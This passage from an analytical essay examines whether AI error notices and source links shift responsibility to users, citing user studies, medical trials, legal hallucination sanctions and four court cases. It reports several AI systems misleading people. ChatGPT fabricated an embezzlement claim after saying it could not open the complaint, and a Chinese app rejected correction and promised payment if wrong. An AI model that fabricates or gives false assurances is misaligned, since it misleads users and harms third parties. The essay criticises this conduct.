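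Users also cannot judge an assistant's accuracy by how often it cites sources. In *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (2026), GPT-5 cited sources more often than Gemini 3 Pro (in 97.8% of responses, compared with 84.7%) but was right less often (85.0% of the time, compared with 93.7%).

Whether a link does more good than harm depends partly on how many people open it. Suppose 60% of readers would accept a wrong answer if it had no link. Suppose also that, with a link to a page that contradicts the answer, 30% of those who open the page still accept it, but 65% of those who don't open the page accept it because the link reassures them. If 26 readers in 100 open the link, as in the experiment by Kim and colleagues, about 56 accept the answer, so the link helps. If only one in 100 opens it, about 65 accept the answer, so the link does harm. The link makes no overall difference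 when one reader in seven opens it.

The 65% is the doubtful figure. Ding and colleagues showed that links raise trust, as did Li and Aral, but neither study tested whether people then act on more wrong answers. In the experiment by Kim and colleagues, people who didn't open the links were no more likely to accept a wrong answer than people who had no links. In several experiments, warnings changed people's trust but not their decisions, and the same may be true of citations.

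### When a citation works as evidence

Effort affects whether readers check sources. The students in the study by Ouyang and Narechania hovered over references more often than they clicked on them, which suggests that people prefer a quick preview to opening a page. An assistant can reduce the effort further by showing the relevant passage beside the claim. Warren and colleagues showed their interviewees designs like this, in which clicking on a citation opened a panel with excerpts from the page.

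Some evidence suggests that putting the support closer to the claim helps. *Linking Event-sequence Data Claims to Analytic Provenance in Chatbots* (2026) describes a data analysis chatbot that let users click on a claim to see the calculation behind it. When the chatbot made occasional errors, people seemed to judge its wrong claims less accurate if they had these links. When it made no errors, people tended to judge its correct claims more accurate with the links.

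In the paracetamol case, a panel quoting the label's line about single doses would have put "1,000 mg" next to "2,000 mg", and the man could have seen the conflict immediately. But an assistant that had checked only the daily total might well have quoted the daily limit instead, giving him a genuine passage from a reliable source that seemed to confirm the mistake.

People presumably check more when a mistake would cause them more harm, but none of these studies tested that properly. Kim and colleagues asked trivia questions, and the browsing data mix serious searches with idle ones. Ding and colleagues found no clear difference in checking between political, factual and complex questions. People can check more than they usually do. In an earlier part of Kim and colleagues' study, 16 people thought aloud while a researcher observed them, and they opened sources at a rate of 64%, compared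 with 26% in the online experiment.

Readers who know little about a subject have less reason to check a source, though they need it most as evidence. A pharmacist would be surprised by a 2,000 mg dose and would open the cited label to see whether she had missed something. A man who has never heard of a single-dose limit has no such reason to open it. He is therefore more likely to trust the answer just because it has a citation, which fits the stronger effect that Li and Aral found among people with less education.

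### Can an unopened source shift responsibility?

According to The Decoder, Google has argued in a legal dispute over AI Overviews that people can simply verify the source. This argument has some merit. A provider can't force anyone to read a page, and opening a link takes a few seconds at most. In Scanlon's example, the resident who never heard the warning about the hazardous waste had no complaint if the officials had made every reasonable effort to reach her. Offering a source could likewise be a reasonable precaution even if few people open it, and the experiment by Kim and colleagues shows that doing so prevents some errors.

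But if the officials had measured how many residents heard their siren and found that it was one in a hundred, they could hardly go on relying on it. Google can count the clicks on its own links far more accurately than Pew can, and it places the summary above the results so that people can get an answer without opening anything. A link can also mislead people in a way the siren didn't, by making a wrong answer seem more reliable to readers who don't open it.

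The argument against the provider is stronger when the answer is wrong and the link appears as support for it. Such a link may count as a partial precaution, but it can't shift responsibility to an ordinary reader who took it to mean that the source agreed. This changes if a specific caveat told the reader what to look up. It also changes if the source does support the answer but is itself mistaken, because then whoever published the source bears much of the blame, even if nobody clicked the link.

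## Can users fairly be expected to check?

Providers tell users to check answers, but most users don't open the sources. It is fair to blame users for this only if checking would have been worth the effort and they could have done it properly.

### When a check pays

Let *e* be the chance that a claim is false, *L* the loss from acting on a false claim, and *c* the burden of checking. Suppose for now that a check always reveals the truth. A user who skips the check faces an expected loss of *eL*, so checking is worthwhile when *eL* is greater than *c*, or when *e* is greater than *c*/*L*. The American judge Learned Hand compared the same three quantities in 1947 to decide whether a company was partly to blame for losing its own barge, which it had left with nobody aboard. The formula therefore has some standing as a test of carelessness as well as of self-interest.

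The table measures everything in minutes and assumes that each check takes two. The losses are invented.

| Claim | Loss if the user acts on it and it is false | Checking pays if the chance of error is above |
|---|---|---|
| The year a film came out, for a chat with a friend | 4 minutes | 50% |
| The opening hours of a museum across town | 60 minutes | 3.3% |
| A safe single dose of paracetamol | 20,000 minutes (two weeks of illness) | 0.01% |

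If the assistant gets 5% of such claims wrong, the user should check the museum's hours, because the expected loss is three minutes. If it gets 1% wrong, the expected loss is 36 seconds and he should go without checking. He can't decide without knowing the error rate, *e*, and a standing notice is the same at either rate.

The user hardly needs to know *e* to decide whether to check a dose, and this is the provider's best point. Even if the assistant were wrong about doses only one time in a thousand, the expected loss from not checking would be 20 minutes, ten times as long as a check takes. Most adults know that too much of a medicine is harmful, so by this reckoning the man with the four tablets should have looked at the packet.

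But he also had to know which claim to look up, and the notice doesn't single one out. If he confirms only the daily limit, he is no safer than before.

Real checks miss some errors, so a check that catches an error with probability *d* is worth making only when *deL* is greater than *c*. In the trivia experiment by Kim and colleagues, even if opening a source caused the whole difference between the people who opened one and those who didn't, it corrected only about one in six of the errors that would otherwise have remained. With a check that weak, the museum's hours would be worth checking only if the chance of error were above 20%. The dose would still be worth checking at any plausible error rate, unless *d* is close to zero, as it is for someone who reads the wrong limit.

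### Checking a whole answer

Now take the answer with 20 claims, each 95% likely to be true. Suppose that finding the 20 facts without an assistant would take three minutes each, or an hour in total, and that reading the answer takes two minutes, so the assistant saves the user 58 minutes. If the user then checks every claim at two minutes each, he spends another 40 minutes, and the saving shrinks to 18. If each check takes as long as finding the fact from scratch, which is quite possible when the links are bad, he finishes two minutes later than if he had never asked.

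In those 40 minutes, the user would find one error on average. Suppose instead that the assistant could mark four claims as doubtful, and that these contained 80% of the errors. Checking only those would take eight minutes and leave a saving of 50 minutes. The user would still keep most of the time saved, while losing a small part of the protection that comes from checking every claim.

A provider can fairly reply that nobody needs to check all 20 claims. A sensible user checks only the two or three he will act on, which takes a few minutes even without labels. This works well when a claim looks important, as a dose does, but less well when a background error makes the conclusion wrong, for example when an assistant calculates a tax bill correctly from last year's rates.

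### People who try and still fail

Three quarters of the people surveyed by Kelley and colleagues said they checked AI output at least some of the time. Even if they do, they may not be able to recognise a wrong answer.

Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, gave 1,298 UK adults descriptions of everyday medical problems. Each participant had to name the conditions that might be responsible and choose what to do, on a five-step scale from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Three groups could consult a language model (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+). The experiment ran from August to October 2024, so these models are now old. A fourth group used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly a search engine or a trusted site such as the National Health Service's.

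When the researchers gave the full descriptions to the models alone, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. People using the same models did so in fewer than 34.5% of cases, and the group without a model had 1.76 times their odds of naming one. The groups did not differ significantly in how well they chose what to do next, and only 43% of all choices were right.

Part of the trouble was that users left out information the model needed, as they did in the opening messages of 16 of the 30 conversations that Bean and colleagues read closely. Bean told NPR that people don't know what they are supposed to tell the model, whereas doctors learn to ask about symptoms that a patient wouldn't think to mention (Riddle, 2026, *ChatGPT might give you bad medical advice, studies warn*). Small differences in wording could also change the model's advice. Two people described the symptoms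 of a bleed around the brain in very similar terms, but the model correctly told one to seek emergency care and told the other to lie down in a dark room.

Users also had trouble telling which of the models' suggestions were correct. The models mentioned a relevant condition in about two thirds to three quarters of the conversations, so many users had a right answer on the screen but left it out of their final answer. On average a model suggested 2.21 conditions, of which 34.0% were correct. Of the conditions in users' final answers, 38.7% were correct, which is barely better than picking from the suggestions at random. One participant explained their choice by saying that "the AI seemed pretty confident". Another checked much more shrewdly, holding back some information to see whether the model's suggestions would fit it.

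The study didn't test whether people look things up after reading an answer, and nobody in it was ill. Someone with a real headache might try harder, or might be too frightened to think clearly. OpenAI objected that the study used an older ChatGPT model and said it had since dealt with some of the problems. That may be so, and a newer model that asked better questions could help with the missing information. Bean and colleagues leave open whether better models would lead users to better decisions. The fourth group's result is harder to explain away, because they used the sources a careful user would check and still did no better than anyone else at deciding what to do.

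Errors in GPT-4o's advice lowered the diagnostic scores even of doctors, who ought to find checking much easier. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports the trial of 44 physicians that NEJM Clinician summarised. The trial took place in Pakistan in the summer of 2025, and the physicians' 20 hours of AI training had covered how to evaluate a model's output critically. Half could consult correct advice on all six cases, while the other half had advice with deliberate errors in three of them. The first group scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning and the second 73.3%, an adjusted difference of 14 points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). If the errors lowered scores only in the three cases that contained them, the difference in those cases was about 28 points.

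The paper attributes this to automation bias, the tendency to defer to a machine. That is probably part of the explanation, but the trial had no group without AI advice. The physicians with the flawed version received bad advice in three cases and also missed the good advice that the others received. *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology* shows how much good advice can help: students who could use a model put the correct diagnosis first in 77.5% of cases, compared with 32.4% for students who couldn't. So some of the 14-point difference may come from missing good advice rather than deferring to bad advice. Either way, 20 hours of training did not enable the physicians to make up for the errors.

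A follow-up trial suggests that more specific cues might help. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports an experiment with 72 physicians and a newer model, ChatGPT-5.1, whose advice again contained errors in three of six cases. Some physicians also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a standard test and, beside each case, a numerical rating and a traffic light based on the judgements of three other models. On average, their reasoning scored 7.6 points higher than that of physicians who saw the advice alone (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). The cues roughly supplied two things that a standing notice leaves out, an error rate and a sign of where the error is. The trial can't separate their effects, and the true benefit could be small.

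### Why lawyers have to check

Courts have little patience with lawyers who don't check. In the best-known case, Steven Schwartz, a New York lawyer, used ChatGPT to research the claim of a passenger injured on a flight, and it invented several court decisions. Schwartz looked for the full text of one and couldn't find it, but assumed it existed because he didn't believe ChatGPT could make up a case. His colleague Peter LoDuca signed the resulting document without reading any of the decisions it cited.

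Judge P. Kevin Castel wrote in *Mata v. Avianca* (2023) that there was nothing improper in using a reliable AI tool for help, but that existing rules "impose a gatekeeping role on attorneys to ensure the accuracy of their filings". He fined the two lawyers and their firm $5,000 for more than carelessness. The lawyers had stood by the cases when the other side and the court questioned them, and Castel wrote that the record would look quite different if they had owned up at that point.

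Damien Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases*, a public database, lists decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on material invented by AI. It contained 1,455 cases in mid-May 2026. Vaquill (2026), a company that sells legal data, counted 2,184 by 10 October, including 1,492 in the United States. Of the US cases it counted, 587 involved lawyers and 885 involved people representing themselves. Many entries record only a warning, and 116 of the 587 involving lawyers record a professional sanction.

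Later judges have been just as firm that lawyers must read the cases they cite. National Law Review's *From Hallucination to Sanctions* (2026) describes a New York lawyer who put a brief through three rounds of AI review but never checked the citations himself. The brief cited 60 cases, 14 of which did not exist. The judge held that submitting cases without reading them would have broken the rules even if she had believed his whole explanation. She entered judgment against his client because of his conduct.

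A lawyer's duty to check is older than chatbots and doesn't depend on any notice, so LoDuca's fault doesn't mean that anyone who relies on a chatbot without checking is solely to blame. He would have been equally at fault if a trainee had invented the cases. Lawyers owe this duty to the court and to their clients, who must be able to rely on what they file, and they have the training and databases to fulfil it. Looking up a citation takes a minute or so, and failing to find it is a strong sign that something is wrong.

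People who represent themselves are a harder case because they are laypeople, yet courts sometimes fine them. DK Law's *AI Is Killing Court Cases Across America*, a law firm's article, cites a Bloomberg Law count of at least 24 such fines since the second half of 2023. That is few compared with the 885 entries in the database, though the two counts come from different sources and cover different periods. Droit-inc's *Jurisprudence inventée par l'IA* (2026) reports that 83% of the decisions in a similar Canadian collection concern people without a lawyer, and that 77% of the proceedings ended in a warning or no recorded sanction. Courts seem to expect laypeople to check what they file but to blame them less when they don't.

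Even this milder duty concerns what a person tells others. Someone who files an invented case wastes the court's time and the other side's money. The man with the tablets passed nothing on. The false statement misled him, and the lawyer's closest counterpart in his story is whoever presented the dose to him as correct. Two Singapore lawyers argue similarly in Business Times' *Chatbot glitches* (2025) that if a lawyer is negligent to trust AI output without verifying it, a bank or retailer is arguably negligent to give customers a chatbot that makes misleading statements nobody has verified.

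### Who can prevent the error most cheaply?

Guido Calabresi, an American legal scholar, argued instead in *The Costs of Accidents* (1970) that the law should minimise the combined cost of accidents and of preventing them. One way is to make the "cheapest cost avoider" bear the loss, meaning whoever could prevent the accident at the least cost. That party will then take a precaution whenever it costs less than the harm it prevents, and nobody else has to work out which precautions are worthwhile. In a 1972 article with Jon Hirschoff, he emphasised who is best placed to compare the two costs and act on the result. For an AI assistant, that comparison requires *e*, which a provider can measure and a user can't.

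Suppose a million people a year ask an assistant about doses, and each would need one minute to check the answer. Together they would spend about 16,700 hours a year. Suppose the provider could instead build a system that compares each dose with the label, for 3,000 hours of work a year. The system might also block correct answers, much as a reminder made GPT-5.4-mini reject many permitted doses. If it blocked 300,000 correct answers a year, and each of those users spent two minutes finding the dose elsewhere, that would add 10,000 hours. The total of 13,000 hours would still be less than users would spend checking. If it blocked 500,000, the total would be about 19,700 hours, and it would take less time for users to check.

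These numbers are all invented, but the structure of the comparison is realistic. A provider does most of the work of its fix once, while users have to check every time, so the case against the provider gets stronger as the number of users grows. The comparison also overstates what users' checking achieves, because it assumes that they all check and that they catch as many errors as the system would.

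The party that can most easily prevent an error isn't always the AI provider. If a pharmacy chain's chatbot tells a customer that she can return an opened thermometer, the company that made the underlying model has no way of knowing the chain's returns policy. The customer would have to search the website or telephone a shop to check. The chain wrote the policy and can test the chatbot against it, so it should bear the loss if the answer is wrong.

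Only the user knows whether he has liver disease or took a cold remedy an hour ago, and he can mention it in a few seconds. He can therefore prevent some errors more easily than anyone else, provided he knows that these facts matter. Many participants in the experiment by Bean and colleagues didn't know what to mention. The easiest solution is then for the assistant to ask and the user to answer, which takes a little effort from both.

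How much checking a provider can fairly expect also depends on the user's expertise. A pharmacist would spot the 2,000 mg dose in a second, whereas a novice has to find the packet, read it and work out which limit applies. So a provider whose product only pharmacists use could reasonably leave them more of the checking. But checking is easy for an expert only when she recognises the error at once, and the physicians in Pakistan were experts by any ordinary standard. A general assistant also shows experts and novices the same notice, so its provider can't justify the notice by what experts could do with it.

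Calabresi's argument supports the fines for lawyers, since they can easily look up a citation. But a company that sells legal research tools may be able to do it even more easily, because it has the database and can automatically look up every citation before the lawyer sees it. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a finding that legal research tools with retrieval still hallucinated at rates of 17% to 33%. It also reports that Lexis, one of the two main American legal databases, plans to do the work once for all its subscribers by flagging court decisions that discuss invented cases, taking readers to the first suspected invention and explaining what is wrong with it.

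If we measure the cost of checking in money, the argument has an unpleasant consequence. An hour of a poor person's time counts as cheaper than an hour of an engineer's, so the poor person looks like the better candidate for checking. People who represent themselves in court often do so because they can't afford a lawyer, and free chatbots are the help they can get. Riana Pfefferkorn analysed who files invented cases in *Who’s Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?*, and in a passage Willison quotes, she calls it "a scandal that so many have been betrayed by them". Counting everyone's hours equally, as the example above does, avoids the worst of this problem.

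Calabresi asked who should pay for a harm, which isn't quite the same as asking who did wrong. Someone can be the cheapest avoider of a harm without having behaved badly. But the duty not to mislead covers only false beliefs that one could reasonably avoid causing, and it is hard to call a precaution unreasonable when it is easy for the provider and burdensome for everyone else.

### If providers paid for everything

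The usual reply is that users would become careless if the provider paid for every loss. Economists call this moral hazard. A person who knows that his insurer will replace his bicycle may not bother to lock it, and a user who knows that OpenAI will pay for his tax mistakes may not bother to read the form. Some errors are also easiest to prevent when both sides take care. If a provider removes nine errors in ten and a quick look by the user would catch half of the rest, a law that rewarded only the provider's effort would be wasteful.

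This is a good reason not to put the whole loss on providers, at least where the loss is financial. It is weaker for bodily harm, because compensation would not restore the man's liver and he already has a strong reason to avoid an overdose. He took the tablets because he thought the dose was safe, and he was probably not thinking about compensation. The concern about incentives also applies to providers. If users bear every loss, a provider gains little by fixing an error that its customers never trace back to it.

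Many legal systems divide the loss when both sides were careless. Hand did this in the barge case. He found that the company should have had someone aboard during working hours, so it recovered only part of its loss from the others at fault. Dividing the loss can make users more careful, but only about things they could have done differently with reasonable effort. The man with the tablets might fairly bear part of his loss, because he had the packet in his hand and didn't look at it. Making him bear any of it would be much harder to justify if he had looked, found the daily limit and thought he had checked.

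## What have courts made of the notices?

Several companies have defended false AI answers in court by arguing that they had warned users or that users could have checked the answers, with mixed results. OpenAI won such a case in the US state of Georgia in 2025, and a Chinese developer won one in Hangzhou later that year. Air Canada lost in British Columbia in 2024, and Google lost in Munich in 2026. All four decisions were made by first-instance courts or tribunals, in four legal systems, so they are early indications more than settled law.

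### The journalist who didn't believe ChatGPT

In May 2023 Frederick Riehl, a journalist, asked ChatGPT about a lawsuit that the Second Amendment Foundation, an American gun-rights group, had brought against the attorney general of Washington state. *Walters v. OpenAI LLC* (2025), a case summary by the law firm Loeb & Loeb, describes what happened. ChatGPT correctly summarised some passages that Riehl pasted in. When he gave it a link to the whole complaint, it replied that it couldn't open links. After he tried several more times, it produced a summary anyway, which said that a radio host, Mark Walters, was accused of embezzling the foundation's money. The real complaint had nothing to do with embezzlement. Riehl already had a copy of it, and within an hour and a half he knew that the summary was false. Walters sued OpenAI for defamation.

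In a court filing, OpenAI listed the warnings Riehl had seen: a line under the text box about inaccurate information, a log-in message that the system "may occasionally generate misleading or incorrect information", and terms of use that required users to verify any text before publishing it.

In May 2025 Judge Cason decided the case for OpenAI on three grounds, without a trial. In *One year on what Walters v OpenAI tells us about AI hallucinations*, Tedone (2026) describes the grounds as independent.

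| Ground | What Walters failed to show | How much the warnings mattered |
|---|---|---|
| Meaning | That a reasonable reader in Riehl's position would have taken the summary as fact | A good deal, along with other signs that it was false |
| Fault | That OpenAI was negligent or, since he was a public figure, that it at least knew the claim was probably false | Somewhat, as one of OpenAI's precautions |
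| Damage | That he had lost anything, which he admitted he hadn't | Not at all |

Any one of these grounds would have defeated the claim, because defamation requires all three elements. The third had nothing to do with the warnings, so OpenAI would have won even without them.

AEI, an American think tank, sets the damages aside and credits the warnings and other "red flags" with defeating the claim. That fairly describes the first ground, but the standing notice was only part of it. In a passage of the order quoted in Goldman's *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination* (2025), Cason describes a user who also knew from experience that ChatGPT produces "flat-out fictional responses". ChatGPT had told Riehl that it couldn't open the document and had no information from the period when it was filed. These specific caveats gave him a much better reason to doubt the summary than the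 line under the text box did. The ruling doesn't settle whether that line alone would have been enough for a newcomer.

Walters also argued that OpenAI was negligent to release a system that it knew would make things up. If he had been right, every "can make mistakes" notice would be an admission of negligence. Cason rejected the argument because it would make OpenAI liable for any error, however careful the company had been, and a publisher isn't negligent merely because it knows it can make mistakes.

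That seems right, but it leaves open how much care is enough. On that question, Walters offered no evidence of what a reasonable publisher would have done, and he didn't challenge the expert who testified that OpenAI led the industry in reducing errors. A better-prepared plaintiff could have asked why the system summarised a document just after responding that it couldn't read it.

### The chatbot that offered to pay

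In June 2025 a man in China used an AI app to look up universities for his sibling's college application, and it gave him false information about a campus. (Sixth Tone, a Shanghai news site, reported that the campus didn't exist; other accounts say the app put a real campus in the wrong place.) When he tried to correct it, the app responded that it was right. According to CTILS's *Chinese AI Service Provider Found Not Liable for Generating AI "Hallucinations"*, it also stated that he would receive 100,000 yuan, about $14,000, if it was wrong, and suggested that he take the matter to the Hangzhou Internet Court, where he sued and lost.

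The court dismissed the claim in December 2025, and the judgment is final because neither side appealed. Liang gives January 2026 in *Hangzhou AI hallucination case*, but Song and Wang, also lawyers, give December, and Sixth Tone reported in January that the claim had been dismissed the month before. Most press coverage of the ruling appeared in January, which may explain Liang's date.

The court did not hold the developer to the app's offer. According to Li (2026), in *AI Chatbot Promised User US$14,000, Court Says It Doesn't Have to Pay*, the court decided that a chatbot's empty promises do not express legal intent. The man therefore had to show that the developer was at fault and that the error had caused him actual harm. Song and Wang report that the developer had met its duty of reasonable care by using standard industry techniques to make answers more accurate and by reminding users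 that the answers might be wrong.

Here the court treated the reminder as one precaution among others, not as the user's agreement to bear the loss. A developer that had printed a warning but done nothing about accuracy could not count on the same result. Scanlon takes a similar view of the hazardous waste, where the warning helps the officials because they have also put up a fence.

The offer of money makes the reminder less convincing as a precaution. A user reads that answers may be wrong, but the app then offers to pay him 100,000 yuan if this one is. The offer is about the specific claim he is asking about, so he could reasonably give it more weight than the reminder. It resembles a "high confidence" label on a false answer, and a general warning probably could not correct it.

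In this case it probably did little harm, because the man was already disputing the answer when the app made the offer. If someone had believed the app because of the offer and then missed an application deadline, the case would have been much harder to decide.

### The link beside the wrong answer

The Civil Resolution Tribunal's *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024) is the closest of the four cases to that of the man with the four tablets, because Air Canada's chatbot gave a wrong answer with a link to the right one.

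Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario in November 2022. That day Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares, the airline's reduced fares for travel after a death in the family. The chatbot answered that passengers who had already travelled could apply for the reduction within 90 days of the ticket's issue. The words "bereavement fares" in the answer were a link to another page of the website, and that page ruled out applications after travel. Moffatt bought two full-price tickets for a total of $1,630.36 (Canadian) and applied within the 90 days, but did not receive the reduction. An Air Canada employee later admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words" but pointed out that it had also provided the link.

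The claim was for negligent misrepresentation, also called negligent misstatement. Moffatt had to show both that Air Canada had been careless and that it was reasonable to rely on the chatbot. The link could have helped Air Canada on the second point, and the airline argued that Moffatt could have found the right policy elsewhere on its site.

Christopher Rivers, who decided the case for the tribunal, didn't accept this. Air Canada hadn't explained why its web page was more trustworthy than its chatbot, or why customers should have to check one part of its site against another. Moffatt had no reason to know which part was accurate. Rivers also rejected what he took to be a suggestion that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, calling it "a remarkable submission". He awarded $650.88 in damages.

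The reasoning applies fairly directly to other links, since users normally assume that a cited source agrees with the answer. Moffatt was also more careful than many users. Moffatt called Air Canada the same day to ask how large the discount would be, and there is no evidence that the employee who answered mentioned the rule about applying before travel.

But the decision doesn't show that a notice would have failed, because the tribunal didn't have one to consider. If the chatbot had carried the line "This assistant can make mistakes. Our fare rules are on the linked page," customers would have known to believe the page when the two differed, and Air Canada would have had a better argument that relying on the chatbot alone was unreasonable. Such a notice is more useful than a general assistant's because it names a single page that settles the matter. Air Canada would still have had to explain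 why it let a chatbot misstate a policy it had written.

Air Canada also claimed that its contract terms protected it, but it didn't show them to the tribunal. Rivers held only that the airline had failed to prove this defence, so he didn't decide whether a suitable clause would have protected it.

Lawyers should not rely too heavily on *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, a small-claims decision. Days after it came out, Hedley (2024) told fellow legal academics that it was low-level and analysed the problem rather superficially.

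### Google's own words

LG München I (2026), one of Munich's regional courts, granted two publishers an interim injunction against Google on 28 May 2026. When someone typed the name of their online shop into the search box, Google suggested adding the German word for "scam". The AI Overview for that search began with "Yes" and described dubious business practices, subscription traps and frequent changes of name. It had confused the publishers with other companies. The first source it listed was a law firm's warning that didn't mention the publishers.

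Google argued that reasonable users can tell from the links that an overview is based on other people's pages, and therefore that Google isn't taking responsibility for the overview's contents. At the hearing its lawyers added that users can check the links and know they need to, because nobody should trust AI-generated information blindly.

The court rejected the first argument and treated the text as Google's own statement because the overview had gone beyond its sources. Google's AI had arranged and evaluated the material in its own words, and none of the linked pages connected the publishers with the other companies.

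The court assumed for the sake of argument that Google was right about what users can check and what they know, but held that a speaker normally remains liable for a statement that further research could disprove. German courts already apply this rule to newspaper headlines, since many people read only the headline. If a headline makes a complete claim, the publisher is liable for it even if the article would have corrected it. An AI Overview is likewise complete in itself, and this one contained no hint that it might be unreliable, so users had no particular reason to check it.

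The court also noted that if everyone treated the overviews as unreliable and opened every link, the feature would lose much of the usefulness that Google claimed for it.

The court held that Google could have compared its text with the linked pages without contacting anyone. It didn't need to decide whether Google should have to check only after a complaint, because the publishers had complained by email and through Google's online form, and Google still hadn't made the comparison.

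The court granted only some of the publishers' requests. It refused to forbid the claim that they sold subscriptions and collected debts by dubious means, which neither overview stated, though a reader might have inferred it. Under the court's test, a speaker is responsible for an unstated claim only if it is factual and readers can hardly avoid inferring it from the text. This is narrower than Leth's view that speakers are responsible for whatever listeners had good reason to assume. The court was protecting free speech, which would suffer if speakers had to anticipate and rule out every possible inference. That is a good reason to limit what the law forbids, but a weaker reason to excuse a company that could have prevented a natural misunderstanding.

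The Decoder's *Landmark German ruling declares Google's AI Overviews are Google's own words* (2026) reports Google's response that AI Overviews are designed to "reflect" information already on the web. This may be true of most of them, but it doesn't address the finding that no linked page contained the disputed connection. As of mid-June, Google was set to appeal, according to Jacqueline So's *Google pushes back against major Munich court ruling* (2026). A full trial could also follow, because the ruling is an interim injunction.

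If Google displayed a prominent notice on every overview, the court could no longer describe an overview as containing no hint of unreliability, which was one of the facts behind its ruling. But the court would still regard the text as Google's own statement, and the rule about statements that readers could disprove would still apply. A notice that answers "may include mistakes" would also seem inconsistent with an overview that begins with "Yes".

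### Why the results differ

| Case | Who sued | For what | Did they have to prove fault? | Did the known reader act on the error? | Who won |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walters | A man the answer was about | Damages | Yes | No | OpenAI |
| Hangzhou | The user | Damages | Yes | He disputed it | The developer |
| Moffatt | A customer | Damages | Yes | Yes | The customer |
| Munich | Companies the answers were about | An order to stop | No | The court considered users in general | Mostly the publishers |

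Much of the apparent conflict comes from the plaintiffs asking for different remedies. In Germany, a court can order the person responsible for an unlawful statement to stop making it, whether or not he was careless. Warnings helped OpenAI and the Hangzhou developer partly as evidence that they had taken care, which is no defence against such an order. If the Munich publishers had sued for damages, Google's precautions might have mattered more.

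Moffatt had to prove carelessness and still won. One difference is that Moffatt believed the answer and lost money because of it, whereas Riehl and the man in Hangzhou both noticed the error. The companies won those two cases, but the rulings are not very informative about users who don't notice an error.

The kind of assistant matters too. Air Canada's chatbot was describing the airline's own policy, which the airline could check more easily than anyone else, just as the pharmacy chain could check its returns policy. A general assistant answers questions about universities, lawsuits and medicines, where its provider didn't write the underlying information. Google falls in between, because it hadn't written the pages about the publishers but its system had access to them when writing its summary.

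The burden of proof also affected the outcomes. Walters had to show that OpenAI fell short of a reasonable publisher's standard, and he had no evidence that it did. In Munich, Google had to show that the most damaging factual claims were true, and it could offer little more than anonymous customer reviews. Air Canada might have done better if it had produced its contract.

The Georgia and Munich courts seem to disagree about readers. Cason thought that a reasonable user like Riehl wouldn't have believed the summary "without attempting to verify it", while the Munich court thought that users of AI Overviews ordinarily have no reason to check. The Munich court's view fits the evidence about ordinary users much better, since people rarely open the sources an overview cites. Cason's view may well be right about an experienced journalist who had the original document, but it would be a mistake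 to extend it to everyone who uses ChatGPT.

The man with the four tablets believed the answer and acted on it, so a provider would have trouble arguing that he wasn't misled, though it could argue that a reasonable person wouldn't have been. If he had asked a general assistant, the provider could point to its warning and the usual technical measures, as the developer did in Hangzhou. He would have to show that the provider should also have checked the dose against the label. If he had asked the chatbot on a pharmacy's website, Moffatt would give him a much better argument, and a link to the correct label wouldn't necessarily defeat it.

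### People who never see the notice

Walters and the Munich publishers weren't using the assistant when it produced the falsehoods about them. OpenAI told the Georgia court that Walters had agreed to its terms of use, but he took no part in Riehl's conversation. A user who reads a notice or agrees to terms can't accept them on behalf of someone else.

A notice can still protect a stranger indirectly, by making readers less likely to believe what the assistant says about that person. If nobody believes that Walters embezzled money, his reputation is safe. So the legal protection ought to depend heavily on whether notices make readers more sceptical, and the experiments give little reason for confidence that they do. A court that assumes a "reasonable reader" heeded the notice may therefore deny a remedy to someone who was harmed because actual readers ignored it.

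Walters made a version of this point in a brief quoted in Law360's *Talk Show Host Says OpenAI Can't Duck Ga. Defamation Suit*, comparing OpenAI to a neighbourhood gossip who admits that a story may not be true and then tells it anyway. If "a liberal sprinkling of disclaimers" were enough, he argued, libel law would be very different. The comparison works well against the standing notice but is less fair to ChatGPT's message that it couldn't open the document, because that message gave the user a specific reason to doubt ChatGPT's account of it. Goldman concludes that if OpenAI's disclaimers are sufficient to prevent liability, there is no point in bringing cases of this kind.

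Robby Starbuck, an American activist, sued Google in Delaware in October 2025, alleging that its AI models had made false accusations about him. He said people who approached him had believed some of the accusations. No reader had believed the claims about Walters, and Riehl's disbelief was a large part of OpenAI's case on the first ground.

The Munich court also pointed out that a victim can't sue an overview's sources over a claim that none of them makes. If Google weren't liable for the claim either, or were liable only when it was obviously unlawful, the victim could be left with nobody to sue.

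The notice is an even weaker moral excuse for harm to these people. Walters couldn't have avoided the false summary by reading a warning or checking anything, and a patient whose doctor looks up a dose with an AI tool is in much the same position.

### What a verdict shows about the duty

A provider can win in court without having met its duty not to mislead. Walters admitted he had lost nothing, which was enough to end his case but doesn't show whether OpenAI took proper care. If Riehl had believed the summary for a week and then forgotten it, ChatGPT would have misled him, but Walters might still have had no damages to claim.

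Even the findings about care were limited, because they relied partly on comparisons with the industry. The Georgia court counted in OpenAI's favour that it led its industry, and the Hangzhou court that the developer used measures common in its own. A company can meet such a standard because its competitors do no better. Goldman points out that OpenAI is so dominant that it more or less sets the standard by which courts will judge it. Learned Hand, the judge in the barge case, dealt with this problem in 1932, when tug owners argued that few others in their trade supplied radios for receiving weather reports. He held that a whole industry may lag behind what reasonable care requires. Reasonable care could likewise require checking doses against labels, even if few AI companies do it.

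Losing a case doesn't prove wrongdoing either. The Munich court could order Google to stop without finding it careless, and a company that summarises billions of pages will sometimes confuse two businesses despite its best efforts. Google's conduct after the complaint is harder to excuse. The publishers wrote to Google on 2 February 2026, and eight days later a search still produced an overview with similar main points.

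## Do consumer, privacy and product laws accept a notice as enough?

Courts consider notices one dispute at a time, after something has gone wrong, while statutes and regulators address them in more general terms. Some laws require a notice, and others treat it as one fact among several or don't accept it as a defence. The table gives the position in December 2026.

| Law or bill | What it makes of a notice | Status |
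|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 50 | Requires a notice that the user is dealing with AI, not that the AI may be wrong | In force since August 2026 |
| New York accuracy bill (A 3411) | Would have required a warning of error | Governor vetoed it in November 2026 |
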